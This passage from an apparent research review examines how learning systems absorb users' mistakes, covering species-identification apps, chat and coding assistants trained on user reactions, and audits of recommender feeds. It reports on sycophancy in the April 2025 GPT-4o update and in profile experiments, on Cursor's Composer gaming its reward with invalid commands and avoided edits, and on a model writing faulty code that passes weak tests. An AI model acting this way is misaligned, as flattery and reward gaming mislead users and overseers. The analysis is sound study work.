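The figures in the middle column are inflated because the experts' votes were also included in the aggregation. On 9,686 records, an expert cast the only vote, so a simple majority always matched the expert. Voters disagreed on only 1,263 records. On the rest, everyone gave the expert's answer, so any aggregation rule that kept the record would too. The two-point gap between Pl@ntNet and a simple majority, roughly 500 records, therefore comes almost entirely from the disputed records.

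The same arithmetic explains why the two-thirds rule, which Lefort and colleagues modelled on iNaturalist's, did poorly. The rule needs two votes, so it automatically fails every record that only an expert has named. On the remaining records, it agreed with the experts about 94 percent of the time. The rule suits Pl@ntNet's data badly because so many plants there have only one vote, but the test does not measure iNaturalist's accuracy.

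The right-hand column is better evidence for weighting because it covers cases in which people disagreed. But weighting helps only if an expert has voted. If 12 beginners misname a plant and no botanist sees it, the algorithm has no better name to choose. More than 310,000 of the users had voted only once, so many plants get few expert votes.

### Giving the AI a vote

Pl@ntNet's model already influences the votes, because users see its suggestions, along with similar pictures, before they choose a name. Lefort and colleagues also tried letting the model vote directly. Its vote could help with the many records that have only one human vote, but treating the model as an ordinary user failed.

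The reason is how users earn weight. A person can identify only so many species, while the model can vote on every photograph. If the model earned credit for 10,000 species in other people's records, at a tenth each, the formula would give it a weight of 28.4, about the same as 38 newcomers. Its votes would then help decide the names that the algorithm used to judge it, so it would often earn credit for agreeing with itself. The researchers found that the model's weight rose drastically and overpowered the human users. The next model would have learned mostly from the previous model's predictions, which the researchers called a "dangerous feedback loop".

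They tested three ways of limiting this, including one that gave the model a fixed weight of 1.7. That is below the threshold of 2, so the model could not validate a record alone. It is just enough to block two mistaken users who each have a weight of 1.95, because their share of the total would fall to slightly under 70 percent. Another version allowed the model only to invalidate records. People could restore a record by adding more votes, but the model could not help replace a wrong name.

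The third version counted the model's vote, again with a weight of 1.7, only when its confidence exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 70 percent gave the best overall results against the experts' answers and kept the most data. But the model was overconfident in its strongest predictions on disputed plants, where a reliable extra vote would be most useful. Lefort and colleagues therefore advised against using this version without first correcting the model's confidence scores.

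Giving the model's vote a fixed weight also does not solve the problem raised on iNaturalist's forum. If a newcomer accepts a suggestion and the model votes for the same name, their combined weight is 2.44, enough to make the record valid. The algorithm would count two votes even though the newcomer may only have repeated the model's answer. Allowing the model only to invalidate records avoids this double counting but results in fewer corrections.

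### Rare species and high averages

iNaturalist's second report attributes the site's high overall accuracy largely to the many records of easily identified species, such as mallards and monarch butterflies. After pooling all five rounds, iNaturalist estimated that only 76 percent of Research Grade records of rare North American insects were correct. The estimate is based on 74 records, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 85 percent. Some of the other 24 percent may have been uncertain rather than wrong.

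The sixth round, held in 2026, showed a similar pattern. A participant in *Accuracy Experiment*, a forum discussion of its results, noted that species with 100 or fewer observations were the least likely to be identified correctly, while those with more than 100,000 were the most likely. Older records also tended to be more accurate, perhaps because people had more time to correct them. One identifier described having to call in more and more people to outvote wrong names left by users who had since abandoned the site.

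Rarity can make a species harder to record correctly. Bürger and Chory report that iNaturalist often suggests more common paintbrushes for *Castilleja puberula*, a plant of conservation concern in Colorado, and that many of its records never reach Research Grade. *Castilleja christii* grows at a single known site in Idaho. Only ten of its 31 records since 2021 had become Research Grade, and users often labeled it as a more common species. Training on those mistaken labels could lead the model to suggest the common species again, although Bürger and Chory did not test this.

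Location can produce a similar loop when it leads the app to leave the correct species out of its suggestions. For *Investigating key drivers influencing AI-based detection and identification of plants*, Charron, Julien and colleagues (2026) uploaded 402 photographs of seven invasive plants that are absent or scarce in Canada. They recorded iNaturalist's first suggestion without a location and again with the location set to Ottawa, to simulate the plants' recent arrival there.

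Without a location, the first suggestion was wrong for 8 to 18 percent of the photographs, depending on the species. With the location set to Ottawa, it was wrong for 68 to 100 percent, and for five of the seven species it was wrong every time. Location made no significant difference for 61 plants already established in the region. A beginner who trusted the list would probably record an invader under the name of a familiar local plant. The app would then have no local sightings of the invader and would continue to treat it as unlikely there.

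Users can ask to see species that the app does not expect nearby, and Charron and colleagues found that this usually brought up the right name. Users can also break the feedback loop by relying on their own knowledge. One user reported an invasive plant, *Echium plantagineum*, in Canada, apparently without using a computer vision suggestion, and government botanists confirmed the identification from dried flowers. Charron and colleagues warn that users who confirm misidentifications could make the apps less accurate, but did not measure whether this had happened.

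Such a loop would barely change a site's overall accuracy. Suppose 98 percent of the site's records show easy species, and 97 percent of those are identified correctly. The other 2 percent show look-alikes, and only 30 percent of those are correct. If a feedback loop cut accuracy for the look-alikes to 10 percent, overall accuracy would fall from 95.7 to 95.3 percent, a smaller change than iNaturalist saw between its first two rounds.

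To test for this feedback loop, researchers could ask experts to label a fixed set of photographs of one look-alike pair, such as *C. densiflora* and *C. exserta*, without seeing anyone else's answers. They could then run successive versions of the model on those photographs and compare changes in its errors with changes in the names users submitted between updates. iNaturalist keeps each record's identification history and retrains its model often enough to make this practical.

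## Chat and coding assistants that learn from user reactions

The companies behind chat and coding assistants keep users' ratings and conversations private, so outsiders can't trace an error through them as they can through iNaturalist's public records. Most of what outsiders know about how these products learn comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI, Meta and the coding company Cursor have described what happened when they trained models on users' reactions.

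### What feedback forms ask

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined how popular products collect feedback. Two of the four researchers worked for the online marketplace eBay, which funded the other two and reviewed the manuscript. The team inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked for feedback: 10 dedicated AI tools (such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), 5 shopping features, 11 features of other sites and apps, and 6 eBay features.

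A typical feedback form starts with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, often followed by a list of common problems and a comment box. Almost all the products asked for negative feedback, but far fewer asked for positive feedback in the same detail. The lists always covered output quality, such as relevance, accuracy and tone, but eBay staff who evaluated 12 of the products found "irrelevant" and "inaccurate" hard to tell apart. That distinction matters for keeping misconceptions out of training data, because a beginner can judge relevance far better than accuracy.

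The researchers recorded 16 features of each form, from its wording to whether users had to log in. None concerned the user's knowledge of the subject, and the study describes no form on which users were asked about it. The form the researchers designed for eBay has no such question either. Unless a company estimates expertise in some other way, it can't tell a beginner's thumbs-down from an entomologist's.

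In interviews, 13 eBay users aged 36 to 70 tried the new form. Most liked having a short list of problems to choose from and an optional comment box. Many doubted that they or other users could recognize a breach of law, copyright or privacy. The researchers suggested calling this option a "potential" issue, to show that eBay did not expect legal expertise. That wording might encourage more people to report such problems, but it would not make them better at recognizing a breach.

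Most of the existing products did not explain what happened to feedback, including whether it would help train the model for everyone or only adjust one user's suggestions. Many also gave users no way to withdraw feedback sent by mistake. The new form gave users six seconds to withdraw it, which is enough to undo an accidental click, but a beginner who learned a week later that the AI was right could not take back a thumbs-down.

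### Meta's training on heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chat assistant, Meta AI, on the heart emoji that users can add to a reply. About 0.1 percent of replies receive one. Hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and often marked a friendly goodbye. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant a week later.

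They first trained a preference model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart, using a million replies, 100,000 of which had one. They then trained three versions of the assistant. All three learned from helpfulness and safety scores based on expert annotators' judgements, and two also learned from predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million messages from real users.

| Weight given to predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
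|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The two versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the higher weight sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to someone who had not ended the conversation.

This is direct evidence that a deployed assistant can learn from users' reactions and then attract more of the same reactions. But the assistant mainly learned a tone. Users gave some of the hearts to factual answers they apparently believed were correct, yet the preference model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. A score that does not depend on truth does not push an assistant towards any particular misconception, but it can reduce accuracy by competing with scores that reward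 correct answers. Helpfulness did fall as the weight on hearts rose.

The preference model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because users rarely reward them. Removing these examples with a simple safety filter made little difference, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score instead. Peng and colleagues' more capable filter had worked better on a similar problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

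OpenAI has described a case in which users' ratings probably contributed to a fault in a released model. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

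OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase.

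OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment, and neither account reports a comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave that result more weight than the testers' doubts.

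Such trials measure thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people use the model. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then tested it partly by counting them, so a good result could not reveal that the ratings were rewarding the wrong behaviour. iNaturalist's test of its model has a similar weakness.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned to offer some early versions to volunteers and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These changes would give ratings less influence, but OpenAI did not propose to stop training on ratings.

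The episode is good evidence that users' approval can help shift the behaviour of a widely used model, but it does not show that novices taught the model a specific misconception. OpenAI identified no false belief that the model had learned from users, and did not compare ratings from people with different levels of knowledge. The model had become too ready to agree in general. An assistant with this fault would support both a beginner who calls a hoverfly a wasp and an entomologist who calls it a hoverfly. It would reinforce each user's own misconceptions without necessarily spreading them to other users.

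### Coding assistants that learn from accepted suggestions

Coding assistants can collect far more reactions than chat assistants, because programmers accept or reject suggestions as they work. In Cursor's code editor, the Tab feature predicts the programmer's next change, and pressing the Tab key accepts it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains the model on these choices. At the time, Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

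In their simplified example, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gains by showing a suggestion only when the user is more than 25 percent likely to accept it. The actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

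The training method makes rewarded suggestions more likely and requires user reactions to the current version of the model. Cursor took only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next one, whereas a wrong label on iNaturalist takes weeks or months to affect suggestions. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion.

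Nothing in the simplified reward depends on whether the code works. Suppose a programmer using the Python language writes a function that starts with an empty list unless the caller supplies one. A beginner may believe that Python creates a new empty list each time the function runs. If the programmer makes the empty list a default value, Python in fact creates it once and reuses it, so items from one run can turn up in the next. These invented figures show how often two groups might accept a faulty suggestion and a correct but longer one:

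| Suggestion | Accepted by beginners | Accepted by experienced programmers | Accepted overall if half are beginners | Accepted overall if 90% are beginners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 54.5% |
| Correct | 40% | 80% | 60% | 44% |

The faulty version earns more reward only if beginners make up more than about 79 percent of users. But the model's input also includes the surrounding code. If beginners' programs look different, perhaps because many follow the same online course, the model could learn to offer the faulty version in those programs and the correct one elsewhere. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, an assistant learned in this way to give harmful advice only to the few simulated users who rewarded it.

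Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that can edit files and run commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reported that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a trial with users, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.3 percent more often, and users sent 3.1 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

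Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward to correct both problems.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users, who are trying to get things done. This is plausible when an agent stops editing files, but users won't complain about a mistake they share. Feedback on Composer's suggested edits also typically arrived within an hour, too soon to reflect a bug that appeared the following month.

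Some of Cursor's checks do not depend on users' opinions. The company runs its own tests on each new version of Composer before release. In part of Composer 2.5's training, an agent removed a feature from a working program, and Cursor rewarded the model for rebuilding it so that the program passed its tests again. A user's misconception cannot affect that reward, but Wen and colleagues found that a model can learn to write faulty code that passes weak tests.

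### GitHub's training data and AI grader

GitHub, the Microsoft company that makes the coding assistant Copilot, has started training on data from many more users. The change took effect on April 24, 2026, for people on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans who do not opt out, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). GitHub may use the suggestions these users accept or modify and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it excludes data from Business and Enterprise customers. Individual plans probably attract more beginners than corporate ones, so the change may increase novices' share of the training data. GitHub had already trained models on Microsoft employees' data and cited higher acceptance rates as evidence of improvement.

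GitHub has described how it trained a model to predict a programmer's next edit. The model first learned from recorded editing sessions by volunteers inside the company. A large AI model, rather than users' reactions, then set the reward by grading the model's suggestions on criteria that included correctness and readability. Users still influenced which version GitHub released. The company trained dozens of candidates a month, tried the most promising on a small share of real requests, and compared how often people accepted or hid the suggestions. Choosing the candidate with the best rates can favour errors that users fail to notice, though probably less strongly than training on every reaction would.

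An AI grader can also introduce a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI grader favour sycophantic answers. They asked Claude to write a scoring guide for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

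The researchers then used these guides to train copies of a small language model. On average, the copies agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases, compared with 36.9 percent for copies trained with guides that favoured the opposite values. Among guides based on 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Replacing users with an AI grader therefore helps only if the grader's instructions reward needed corrections.

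### Whether programmers accept correct code

Whether a code suggestion is accepted depends partly on the programmer and the situation. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared accepted and rejected suggestions in a large industrial dataset. Accepted suggestions tended to have less code before them, to appear in older versions of the editor, and to be shown to developers and in projects with a history of frequent acceptance. A model trained with a reward based on acceptance may therefore get most of its positive examples from people who accept nearly everything, whose choices reveal little about the code.

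Experienced people accept faulty code too. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and found that 99.1 percent had accepted AI-generated code that later proved to have a subtle bug. The percentage could be this high even if few accepted suggestions were faulty. If one in 1,000 contained such a bug, a developer who had accepted 5,000 would have a 99.3 percent chance of having accepted at least one faulty suggestion.

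In the same survey, 93.1 percent of respondents said an AI had solved a problem in a way they could not explain afterwards. Developers who read code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. Understanding the code depended on having written it or sharing the team's conventions, not on seniority. An operator who gave senior developers' choices more weight might therefore gain less than expected.

The evidence on beginners is less direct. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) reports that 65.2 percent of one group of students at some point submitted code that closely matched the model's output, though none did so on their first attempt. ChatGPT often apologized for its mistakes and sometimes defended them, which may have increased students' trust. *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches when Solving Natural Language Programming* (2026) cites earlier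 research suggesting that novices may accept code without knowing whether it is correct, and so form new misconceptions. These findings make it plausible that beginners approve more errors than experts, but they do not include the acceptance rates needed to replace the invented ones in the Python example.

Unlike answers in many other subjects, code can be tested by running it. A beginner who accepts a line that crashes the program finds out quickly and will probably remove it. Errors are more likely to remain if the program seems to work at first, as it does with the reused list or a hidden security flaw.

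### Profiles and memory

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested personalization, using 14 models and 3,298 messages. Each message was written as if from an invented user and designed to draw sycophantic agreement. They compared each model's replies with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user, and also tried adding long conversations.

| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
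|---|---|
| The user's profile | +7.0 points |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.5 points |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding | +2.4 points |
| A long conversation that revealed a user's personality, without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| A long conversation about science, mathematics and coding, without a profile | −1.5 points |

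Another person's profile made little difference, so adding a description of someone was not enough to produce the effect. Personal conversations, however, increased agreement even when they came from a different user. The user's own profile had the most influence when it appeared directly before the message.

All 14 models inappropriately agreed with users more often when they saw the user's profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, the models inappropriately agreed with 34.2 percent of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0 percent from those who seemed most open to it.

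The profiles and users were artificial, so the results do not show how often this happens in real products. The experiment also started with finished profiles, so it left out the note-taking step, where Bensal and colleagues found that corrections tend to get lost. Jain, Park and colleagues found in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that past conversations, as well as stored profiles, could make models agree with users more.

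OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general increase. In its first account of the GPT-4o update, the company nevertheless proposed more personalization as part of its response, including a choice of personalities. Letting users choose an assistant's tone does not necessarily make it agree with their errors, but these experiments suggest that developers should test whether it does before adding such features.

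In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) hypothesize that chat assistants could create a tighter feedback loop than social media feeds. A feed mostly chooses among existing posts, while an assistant can write a new argument to answer a user's latest objection and may remember what the user accepted in an earlier session. Such an assistant might strengthen a mistaken belief over several conversations even if every example it gave was true, as Batista and Griffiths's model predicts.

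### Feedback loops under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems, which include many systems used in hiring, education and credit scoring, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" and take appropriate measures against any feedback loops that remain. Frik and colleagues note that the Act also requires providers to collect and analyse data on how these systems perform throughout their lifetime.

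The Act originally applied these rules from August 2026 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and from August 2027 to those built into regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. General chat assistants, code completion tools and species identification apps usually fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 15 would not normally require their developers to prevent the loops described here.

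## Audits and field experiments on feeds, shops and question sites

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data behind a commercial video feed or online shop, but they can open accounts and record what it recommends. Researchers have used this approach to track false claims about vaccines, cancer and conspiracies, which they can check against established facts. Other researchers have altered votes or popularity counts to see how one user's approval affects the next user's.

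### How an audit works

In a sock-puppet audit, a program runs accounts that pose as ordinary users. The researchers typically:

1. Open new accounts with similar ages, locations and other details.
2. Give each account a history, for example by having it watch videos that all make the same false claim.
3. Record what the platform recommends and label each item as promoting the claim, debunking it or neutral.
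4. Compare these recommendations with those that other accounts receive, or with what the same account received earlier.

An audit of an insect identification app could use scripted accounts that tap "wasp" for every hoverfly. If "wasp" then moved up those accounts' lists, the app would have learned from the taps. The audit could not show that real beginners tap "wasp", because the researchers scripted the taps. It also could not show that the suggestion convinces anyone, because scripted accounts have no beliefs. It would probably miss changes to the model that all users share, because a few dozen accounts would barely affect that model.

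Scripted bots can also exaggerate the learning step. Stray and colleagues point out that bots may be more rigid than people, who don't click on everything that fits their views. A bot that clicks on all of it can make a platform seem to recommend much more extreme material than its users would see.

Audit results can also go out of date quickly. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine person-months repeating earlier audits. In the main original study, following an account had changed recommendations the most. More than three years later, watching a video had the largest effect. The choice of metric alone could also completely change the findings. Data requested under EU privacy law suggested that TikTok had ignored the audit bots' likes and follows in some tests. An audit could therefore find that liking false videos has no effect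 because the platform ignored the likes.

### Anti-vaccine books on Amazon

Amazon provides one of the clearest cases of a system learning from misinformed behaviour. In *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, Juneja and Mitra (2021) ran 40 Amazon accounts for a week in August 2020. They gave 36 of them a history around books that promoted vaccine misinformation, debunked it or were neutral, or around their writers. They built these histories through six kinds of action, such as searching for a book, clicking on it or adding it to the cart. They left the other four accounts without a history to measure chance differences.

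Only actions that included a click changed the homepage. For accounts that clicked on one misinformative book a day, the share of analysed homepage recommendations that promoted misinformation rose to 100% on the fourth day. Accounts that clicked on neutral books saw no misinformation there. Accounts that also put the misinformative books in the cart saw less of it than those that only clicked. A nurse who clicked on these books to find out what anxious patients were reading would have sent Amazon the same signal.

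In search results, by contrast, an account's history made little or no difference under three of the sorting options. Under the default option, results varied so much by chance that the researchers could not tell whether history had an effect.

A second part of the audit comes closer to showing one group of users affecting another. Without logging in, Juneja and Mitra collected 16,815 recommendations from product pages that came up in searches about vaccines. About 13 percent promoted health misinformation and 2 percent debunked it. In the list of what customers buy after viewing an item, many misinformative products led only to one another. The researchers infer that Amazon had learned this pattern from earlier shoppers, whose purchases then determined what a newcomer saw. If so, that would be learning through the shared route. But the audit recorded only Amazon's output, and the earlier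 shoppers may have bought these products because they already agreed with their claims.

### Reversing the effect on YouTube

If a platform has learned a false interest, new behaviour may remove it. Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, tested this in March 2021 with 50 bot runs, ten for each of five conspiracy theories. Each bot watched 40 videos that promoted a theory and then 40 that debunked it. The researchers labelled the recommendations that YouTube showed beside videos at the start, after the first 40 and after all 80.

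| Theory | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|
| 9/11 was an inside job | Promoting share rose from 14% to 43% | Promoting share fell to 13% |
| Vaccines are harmful | Promoting share rose from 2% to 13% | More debunking videos |
| Aircraft spray dangerous chemicals | No significant change | Debunking share rose from 3% to 19% |
| The Earth is flat | No significant change | Debunking share rose from 16% to 48% |
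| The moon landing was fake | No significant change | No significant change |

Misinformation increased significantly for only two of the five theories, and in both cases the debunking videos improved the recommendations. On chemical spraying and the flat Earth, the bots ended up with better recommendations than at the start. The change in YouTube's recommendations could therefore be reversed, at least after a short viewing history. However, the researchers chose the debunking videos for the bots. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory is unlikely to watch 40 videos against it, so the result doesn't show how often real users stop getting such recommendations.

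The researchers also compared their results with a similar audit from 2019, after which YouTube promised to reduce misinformation. For vaccines, the share of misinformation among "up next" videos rose from 1 to 11 percent, while the share of debunking videos fell from 77 to 19 percent. Many new vaccine videos appeared during the pandemic, between the two audits, so the algorithm may not have caused the change. Recommendations about the moon landing improved.

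### TikTok in 2025 and 2026

According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), many earlier audits examined YouTube because its data service made them practical, but it no longer does. Several recent audits examine TikTok instead. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. They used a language model to decide, from each video's description and transcript, whether the account's imaginary owner would like it.

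The most informative test used 32 TikTok accounts, eight for each of four topics. Each account watched 25 videos about its topic and then used the main feed for about an hour a day over 15 days. The accounts watched, liked and bookmarked every video that matched their views and any cooking video that appeared. TikTok showed 5,117 videos about US politics, 735 about the flat Earth, 126 about vaccines and only six about climate change.

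Results differed greatly between accounts for the two most obvious misconceptions. Anti-vaccine accounts saw an average of two videos about vaccines in 15 days. Flat-Earth accounts saw many more about a flat Earth, mostly from believers, although cooking videos took over after about five days. The researchers cannot say whether TikTok suppressed some topics on purpose. Popularity alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since vaccine hashtags were about as popular as those about US politics. The accounts also showed a strong interest in cooking, which gave TikTok an easy alternative to recommend. A person with fewer interests might not provide one.

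A misconception can lead to false suggestions even if a platform learns nothing from the user's past activity. In May 2026, Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used 30 new TikTok accounts to search for information about breast cancer (*How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, 2026). They changed only the wording of the searches and had an AI model label 7,199 relevant results.

| Kind of search | Example | Possible misinformation before diagnosis | Possible misinformation during treatment |
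|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | "core needle biopsy breast" | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Other patients' experiences | "breast cancer not alone" | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Alternative medicine | "breast swelling herbal remedies" | 54.1% | 53.5% |

Searches for other patients' experiences returned the least misinformation, so everyday language was not the problem. The "alternative medicine" group also included searches such as "avoid biopsy breast lump", which express distrust of doctors without asking for a remedy. A beginner who already holds a false belief may therefore type it into the search box and get results that repeat it, without any feedback loop. An audit of real users' screens could easily mistake those results for evidence that the system had learned the users' errors.

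The labels are rough because the AI model judged each video from a single screenshot. The accounts opened the videos they found, so TikTok may have counted that as some interest. The study did not test people who have no view yet and search in neutral terms, although they may be the easiest to influence.

### What users would have watched anyway

When an account that follows every recommendation ends up watching extreme videos, the person it imitates might have chosen even more extreme ones, so the result doesn't prove that the recommendations are to blame. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used the recorded viewing histories of real Americans to separate the effect of recommendations from users' own choices.

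For each of 125 people, four bots watched the same 60 videos the person had watched, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one picked the top suggestion beside each video, one picked a random suggestion beside it, and one picked a random suggestion from the homepage. All three watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bot that copied the person. The gap was largest for people who watched the most far-right material.

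In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to the viewing habits of a moderate user. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the suggestions beside each video after the bots had watched about 30 videos, regardless of how long their earlier history was. On the homepage, a small share of far-right videos remained after 90 videos, and the share fell more slowly for bots with a longer history.

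These results are strong evidence that YouTube was not generally pulling people towards the extremes in early 2023. They do not apply to the period before YouTube's major changes to its recommendations in 2019. The comparison also cannot fully separate people's own preferences from the algorithm's influence, because earlier recommendations had probably helped shape the histories that the bots copied. Any tastes that YouTube had already influenced would count as the person's own.

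The researchers measured partisanship and gave every video from a channel the same score, which is the main limitation for studying misconceptions. A channel's partisanship does not determine whether it is right about vaccines, for example. Amazon's homepages also show that one platform's moderating effect does not necessarily extend to another.

### Short exposure to slanted recommendations

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube to test whether recommendations change people's minds. In four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants, they measured attitudes to gun control or the minimum wage.

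In the first three experiments, people watched a starting video and then chose four more, each from a list of four real YouTube videos. In the balanced version, two of the four options took the same side as the video they had just watched, compared with three in the slanted version. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, far longer than the media exposure in most comparable experiments.

The slanted lists changed what people watched but hardly moved their attitudes. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. On a scale from 0 to 1, the only significant changes in opinion on the two policies were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in the third experiment. A shift of 0.04 would occur if about one person in six moved one step on every five-point question.

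The researchers found no substantial polarizing effect in any of the four experiments. In the fourth, they removed choice and assigned some people a series of increasingly extreme videos. The experiments were large enough to detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04, so they would probably have detected a substantial effect. The starting video did influence moderates, which shows that the method could detect persuasion.

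This evidence makes it unlikely that one session of somewhat slanted recommendations greatly changes most people's views on a familiar political issue. But the two versions differed by only one video in each list of four, and both recommended videos on the subject. The researchers say they cannot rule out effects from months of viewing, effects on a small group of vulnerable people, or larger effects on less familiar issues, where opinions may be easier to change. Most Americans have heard arguments about guns for years, but novices' misconceptions often concern unfamiliar subjects, such as hoverflies, on which a beginner may have no opinion before using an app.

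The kind of content may also matter. An experiment on X during the 2024 US election campaign changed how much political hostility people saw in their feeds. One expert told Science Media Centre Spain that such changes measurably affected polarization, whereas changing only a feed's political balance often did little. The expert cautioned that the effects were short-term and that participants' feeds were already full of politics during a heated campaign. Like the YouTube experiments, this one studied attitudes, which can become more hostile without anyone adopting a false belief.

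### The effect of the first vote

On sites that rank comments or answers by votes, each vote is both feedback and a signal to the next reader. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested how much that signal influences readers on a news discussion site. Over five months, they randomly gave 101,281 new comments an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote, so the groups did not differ systematically in quality.

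The fake up-vote made further positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25 percent on average. The fake down-vote had no lasting effect. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains that it attracted more down-votes, but also enough extra up-votes to cancel them out. The up-vote's effect depended on the topic and on whether the reader and commenter were friends.

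The experiment provides direct evidence from a live site that one user's approval leads to more approval, regardless of merit. It also suggests a way that misconceptions could last: other users may add to a beginner's approval of a wrong answer, but are more likely to correct a beginner's rejection of a right one. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers did not classify the comments as true or false.

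Later results from Reddit, a much larger discussion site, showed less sign of correction. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) describes a similar experiment on 93,019 posts. After the researchers reduced the influence of a few extremely popular posts, an initial up-vote significantly raised the final score and an initial down-vote significantly lowered it. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) points out that Reddit ranks posts partly by score, whereas the earlier site ordered comments only by time. This is a likely reason for the different result, because a down-vote on Reddit also hides the post from some of the people who might have corrected it.

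Final vote scores can be a poor guide to what users would have chosen independently. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) cites an online game in which people picked the better of two images without seeing votes or rankings. Across 400 pairs, the images' Reddit scores did not predict the players' choices very well. The paper also cites research showing that most Reddit users do not read the articles they vote on.

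### False popularity in a music market

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested an error much larger than a single vote. Their 12,207 participants used an online market where they could listen to unknown songs and download them for free. After letting genuine popularity develop, the researchers showed some later visitors an inverted chart, in which the most downloaded of the 48 songs appeared to have the fewest downloads, the second most downloaded the second fewest, and so on.

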